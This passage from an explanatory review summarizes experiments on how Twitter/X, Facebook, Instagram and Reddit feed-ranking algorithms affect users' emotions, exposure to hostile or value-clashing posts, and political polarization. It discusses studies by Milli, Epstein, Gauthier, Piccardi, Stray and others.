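Readers slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but preferred chronological political tweets to ranked ones. The ranked tweets made them happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Twitter's internal tests had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the platform, and Milli and colleagues had expected a feed that keeps people coming back to leave them happier and less angry.

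The comparison accounts for whom people chose to follow, which earlier studies of angry tweets often did not. But the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and rating 20 tweets one by one is not much like scrolling. The worse feelings about the other side were immediate reactions to single tweets and may have faded within the hour.

### Why X showed people posts that clashed with their values

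*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of how this can happen. In September and October 2024, the researchers collected the ranked "For You" feeds and the "Following" feeds of 715 US users of X, who had installed a browser extension for the study. The users also completed a standard psychological survey of 19 basic values, such as tolerance, tradition and hedonism. The researchers labelled the values expressed in the posts and tested whether ranking amplified the values each user held.

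X's ranking was more likely to boost posts that clashed with users' values, even though the accounts they followed mostly matched those values. The researchers attribute this to replies, because people mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with but often replied to things they objected to. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet the posts that X amplified resembled the ones people had replied to. This fits the published code from 2023, in which a reply could count for far more than a like.

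The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. In an article republished by Stuff, the researchers say their evidence suggests that Democrats object more to the posts they reply to, which leads the system to show them more posts like those. But there may be a simpler explanation. The same article reports that, across users, X was most likely to amplify posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and to demote posts about caring for others and protecting nature. If everyone's feed shifted in that direction, the average Democrat's feed would clash more with their values even if both parties replied in the same way. The study was observational, so it can't fully separate the two explanations.

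*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found a similar asymmetry on X, using AI agents in place of users. For left-leaning users, the ranked feed contained 80% more toxic content and 22% more right-leaning content than the "Following" feed. For right-leaning users, it contained 17% less left-leaning content, with no significant difference in toxic content.

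X did not respond to 404 Media's questions, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, largely confirmed the explanation based on replies. Bier wrote that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. He also wrote that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. According to Bier, X had changed this a month earlier by boosting predicted replies fifteenfold when the post came from a friend, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Epstein and colleagues collected their data nearly two years before that change, so their results can't show whether it worked.

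### What would people get if they chose?

Both studies support the claim that engagement is a poor proxy for what users value, but mainly for political content and for some kinds of engagement. Likes and reposts tracked people's values fairly well in 2024, and in 2023 users slightly preferred the ranked feed as a whole to the chronological one. The problem was that the ranking treated an angry reply as a sign that the user wanted more such posts, which a platform can fix by changing the weight it gives replies. People may also want to read posts that clash with their values. A conservationist, for example, may well want to read a post in favour of a new oil field. Such a clash is therefore weaker evidence that a post is unwanted than the answers Milli and colleagues got by asking users directly about each tweet. Neither study tested whether X had changed what its users wanted, as the stronger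 alignment claim requires.

Ranking posts by what users say they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues scored the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated (1 for wanted, 0 for indifferent, −1 for unwanted) and built a new feed from the top ten. This feed was happier and less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranked feed. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new feed also had fewer posts from political opponents. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either party.

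Members of Epstein's team have also built feeds around people's broader values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that these feeds differed substantially from engagement-ranked ones. Epstein warns that such feeds could become "value echo chambers", in which people see only posts that share their values.

A small change to the method may avoid some of this. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between tweets that a reader wanted equally by favoring the less hostile ones, the new feed had much less hostile content than either of Twitter's feeds, without showing people more from their own side. They had only 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had already picked about half of them. A platform could choose from thousands, including civil posts from the other side that rarely reach the top of an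 engagement-ranked feed.

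## Does changing a feed change people's political attitudes?

Large changes to what people see on social media have had small effects on their political attitudes, or none that researchers could detect. In 2020, three experiments on Facebook and Instagram altered users' feeds for three months without measurably changing their political attitudes. On X in 2023, switching to the ranked feed moved some people's opinions to the right but didn't make them more hostile to the other party. Two later experiments slightly reduced partisan hostility by using rankings that researchers had designed for that purpose.

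### Three months of altered feeds on Facebook and Instagram

The 2020 experiments came from a project that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran with outside academics around the US presidential election. According to Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, took no money from Meta, and registered their analysis plan before the data were available. Meta could not block publication. But Meta delivered the altered feeds and used an internal Facebook classifier to label users and sources as liberal or conservative, so the academics depended on the company for much of the measurement.

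In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), the political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, these rose by about 15% and 69%, while users saw fewer uncivil posts. Guess's school, Princeton SPIA (2023), reported no significant change in affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge. More untrustworthy content and less incivility could push attitudes in opposite directions, so this result doesn't rule out an effect from either.

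In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts, about a quarter of what people normally saw, from some Facebook users' feeds. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that this cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, though such sources had made up only 2.6% of the average feed. Participants knew less about the news as a result, but their polarization did not change significantly.

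Nyhan and colleagues tested the echo-chamber theory on 23,377 Facebook users. Half of the median American user's feed came from friends, pages or groups that shared the user's politics, and about 15% came from sources on the other side. From 24 September to 23 December, the researchers ranked all posts from like-minded sources, including posts unrelated to politics, lower in the treatment group's feeds. The like-minded share fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. People in the treatment group saw less uncivil language and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. The two groups did not differ measurably on eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

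This is good evidence that reducing like-minded content for three months does little to change political attitudes, but weaker evidence about how an echo chamber affects people over the years in which it forms. Most of the posts that replaced like-minded ones came from politically mixed sources rather than from opponents, and only about 7% of the median user's feed was political. Nyhan and colleagues also chose, for ethical reasons, to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it. Liu and colleagues did increase it in their YouTube experiments and found little effect, but only over a single session.

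In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that the chronological experiment compared the chronological feed with a temporarily altered version of Facebook's ranked feed. After the election, Meta changed its algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, which reduced misinformation in the control group's feed. Some of the 69% difference in untrustworthy content may therefore exist because the ranked feed contained less misinformation than usual. Random assignment still makes the comparison of attitudes fair for those months. But if Facebook's ordinary ranking polarized people more than the temporary version did, the experiment could have missed that effect. This objection applies less to the other two experiments, because both their groups kept the ranked feed.

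### Turning X's algorithm on and off

All three Meta experiments took something away from people who had used ranked feeds for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using a ranked feed. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and a ranked one. Without X's cooperation, the researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm off and of turning it on.

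| Answers after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Share of chosen priorities that Republicans favour, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |

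Turning the algorithm on moved an index of all the questions on policy and current news by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning it off did not have the opposite effect. The index moved by 0.02 SD, which was not significantly different from zero. Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people identified with. The conservative shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

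Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain why the two switches had such different effects. X's ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and it showed people more conservative posts and more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did. If a user switches to the ranked feed and follows ten conservative activists she finds there, their posts will still appear when she goes back to the chronological feed. A long-time user of the ranked feed may have followed the same activists long ago, so turning off the algorithm would leave much of its influence in place.

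The data fit this explanation fairly well. People who switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues also checked what each person's chronological feed would contain after the seven weeks, for participants who had let a browser extension record it. It contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one. Turning the algorithm off made no significant difference to this measure. In the table, people who switched to the ranked feed also gave answers close to those of people who had always been on it. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups had originally chosen different feeds and may have differed in other ways.

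If this explanation is right, Meta's null results show only what happens when ranking stops, not what users would believe if Facebook had never ranked their feeds. Gauthier and colleagues add that experiments in which people left Facebook entirely, and so also stopped seeing the accounts they followed, have found some political effects. One such experiment in 2018 reduced polarization. But leaving Facebook also removes friends, groups and advertisements, so these studies can't isolate the effect of ranking.

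There are two reasons to be careful about applying the X result to Facebook. The effect of turning the algorithm on comes from only 1,206 people, all of whom had rejected X's default feed. They were older, better educated and more frequent users of X than the other participants. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could explain part of the asymmetry. The feeds also worked differently. Nyhan and colleagues describe social media feeds as typically limited to accounts people already follow, which would have made Facebook's ranking less likely to introduce users to new activists.

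### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between X's two feeds changes many things at once, including how much news and entertainment people see. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only the position of hostile political posts. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's ranked feed and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of these features. About a tenth of the posts in participants' normal feeds met this standard.

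The study took place in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. It lasted ten days, with the first three used only to record people's normal feeds. In one experiment, the treatment group then saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group, and the next day rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer. In a parallel experiment, the treatment group saw 23% more hostile posts and rated the other party 2.5 degrees colder.

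Both results only just reached statistical significance, with confidence intervals of roughly 0.2 to 4.1 degrees and 0.2 to 4.8 degrees. They are more convincing together, because two separate groups moved in the directions the researchers had predicted. Most participants also noticed no change in their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Oddly, a 23% increase had about as much effect as a 91% cut, possibly because the added posts all agreed with the reader's politics and so were mostly attacks on the other side. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder in surveys inside the feed, but the survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions.

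### Six months of "prosocial" rankings

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique on a larger scale. The experiment ran on the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 American desktop users between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included the presidential election. Each person kept the platforms' own rankings or received one of five alternatives, three of which the researchers had picked through a competition. "Bridging" posts have qualities that might help people get along across political divides, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.

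| Alternative ranking | Affective polarization | Reported user experience |
|---|---|---|
| Move bridging posts up | −0.015 SD | −0.025 SD |
| Move bridging posts up and toxic posts down | −0.042 SD* | −0.016 SD |
| Replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | −0.020 SD | −0.064 SD* |
| Replace political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties to value | −0.011 SD | −0.010 SD |
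| Add posts from reliable news outlets across the spectrum | −0.044 SD* | −0.068 SD* |

An asterisk marks a result that is significant at the 5% level. Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD, which was also significant. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes, so one false positive at that level would not be surprising. All five estimates point the same way, which is some evidence of a real effect, but they are not fully independent because the five groups shared one control group. The result of Piccardi and colleagues also makes a real effect more plausible. The Meta experiment on like-minded sources could rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more, so it would almost certainly have missed one this small.

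The alternative rankings did not significantly change support for partisan violence, the outcome closest to radicalization. They also did not significantly change empathy with the other party, well-being or knowledge of the news.

The rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X, where people had averaged about three minutes a day on desktop. A platform can therefore sometimes reduce hostility without people using it less. But users reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly with the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these rankings may have shown people unpleasant news or crowded out posts they found valuable.

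### How large is a degree and a half?

Stray and colleagues also report the result as a 1.48-degree fall in the thermometer gap. In the United States, this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so they compare the effect to reversing about two and a half years of growing polarization.

Expressing the effect in years of polarization makes it easier to grasp but leaves out the size of the gap and the uncertainty of the estimate. The average gap was about 40 degrees, so the new rankings removed less than 4% of it. The thermometer result on its own was significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 degrees, or five years' worth of polarization, to no change. If the national trend continued at the same pace and the effect did not grow, the gap would return to its original size in two and a half years.

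The estimates suggest that about half of the gap's narrowing came from people becoming cooler towards their own party rather than friendlier to their opponents. The 2.1 degrees in the study by Piccardi and colleagues measures only warmth towards the other party, so the two numbers are less comparable than they look.

The comparison also can't show how much of the national rise came from feed algorithms. Polarization was growing long before Facebook existed. The yearly rise is an average for the whole country, whereas the participants were volunteers who used social media on a desktop, and 62% of them were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

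### When ranking changes what people post

Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that studies of individual users' beliefs miss how ranking gradually changes the supply of posts, as people learn what spreads and write accordingly.

Suppose 10% of political posts would be hostile if a platform had never ranked by engagement, but after years of ranking 15% are, because politicians and commentators have learned that hostility gets attention. Ranking also moves hostile posts up the feed, so they make up 18% of what users see. An experiment that gives some users a chronological feed will compare 18% with 15%. It will miss the rise from 10% to 15%, because both groups see posts written by people who have already adapted to the ranking.

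Clementson's commentary explains how this could happen but doesn't measure how much it has. It also shows why small effects on individual users are compatible with a large effect on public debate. To measure that effect, researchers would need to track what the same accounts post before and after a platform changes its ranking, or compare whole communities that get the change at different times.

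The same reasoning applies to changes that improve a feed. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because journalists and politicians would then have a reason to post more constructively. They could not test this with a browser extension. Creators might also learn to imitate whatever the software counts as constructive without becoming less hostile.

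### Did the existing rankings cause the hostility?

A new ranking can lower polarization even if the old one never raised it. Suppose the average thermometer gap is 40 degrees under a platform's current ranking, 40 under a chronological feed and 38.5 under a ranking that favours constructive posts. Switching to the constructive ranking would narrow the gap by 1.5 degrees, even though the current ranking is no more polarizing than a chronological feed. The experimental rankings also did far more than undo engagement ranking. Piccardi and colleagues hid nearly all hostile posts, including many that a chronological feed would probably have shown, and one of the rankings tested by Stray and colleagues added news from outlets that users had not chosen to follow.

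Indirect evidence suggests that X's ranking should increase affective polarization. Piccardi and colleagues found that seeing more hostile posts makes people colder towards the other party, and Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked feed contained more hostile posts than its chronological one. But Gauthier and colleagues tested the effect of ranking directly and found no such increase over seven weeks. The difference in hostile posts between the two feeds may be too small to matter, or the extra entertainment in the ranked feed may offset it. Ranking may also have a real effect that was too small for the study to detect. Judging by its published significance level, their estimate is still compatible with an increase of about 0.03 SD, roughly the size of the reduction that Stray and colleagues achieved with their alternative rankings.
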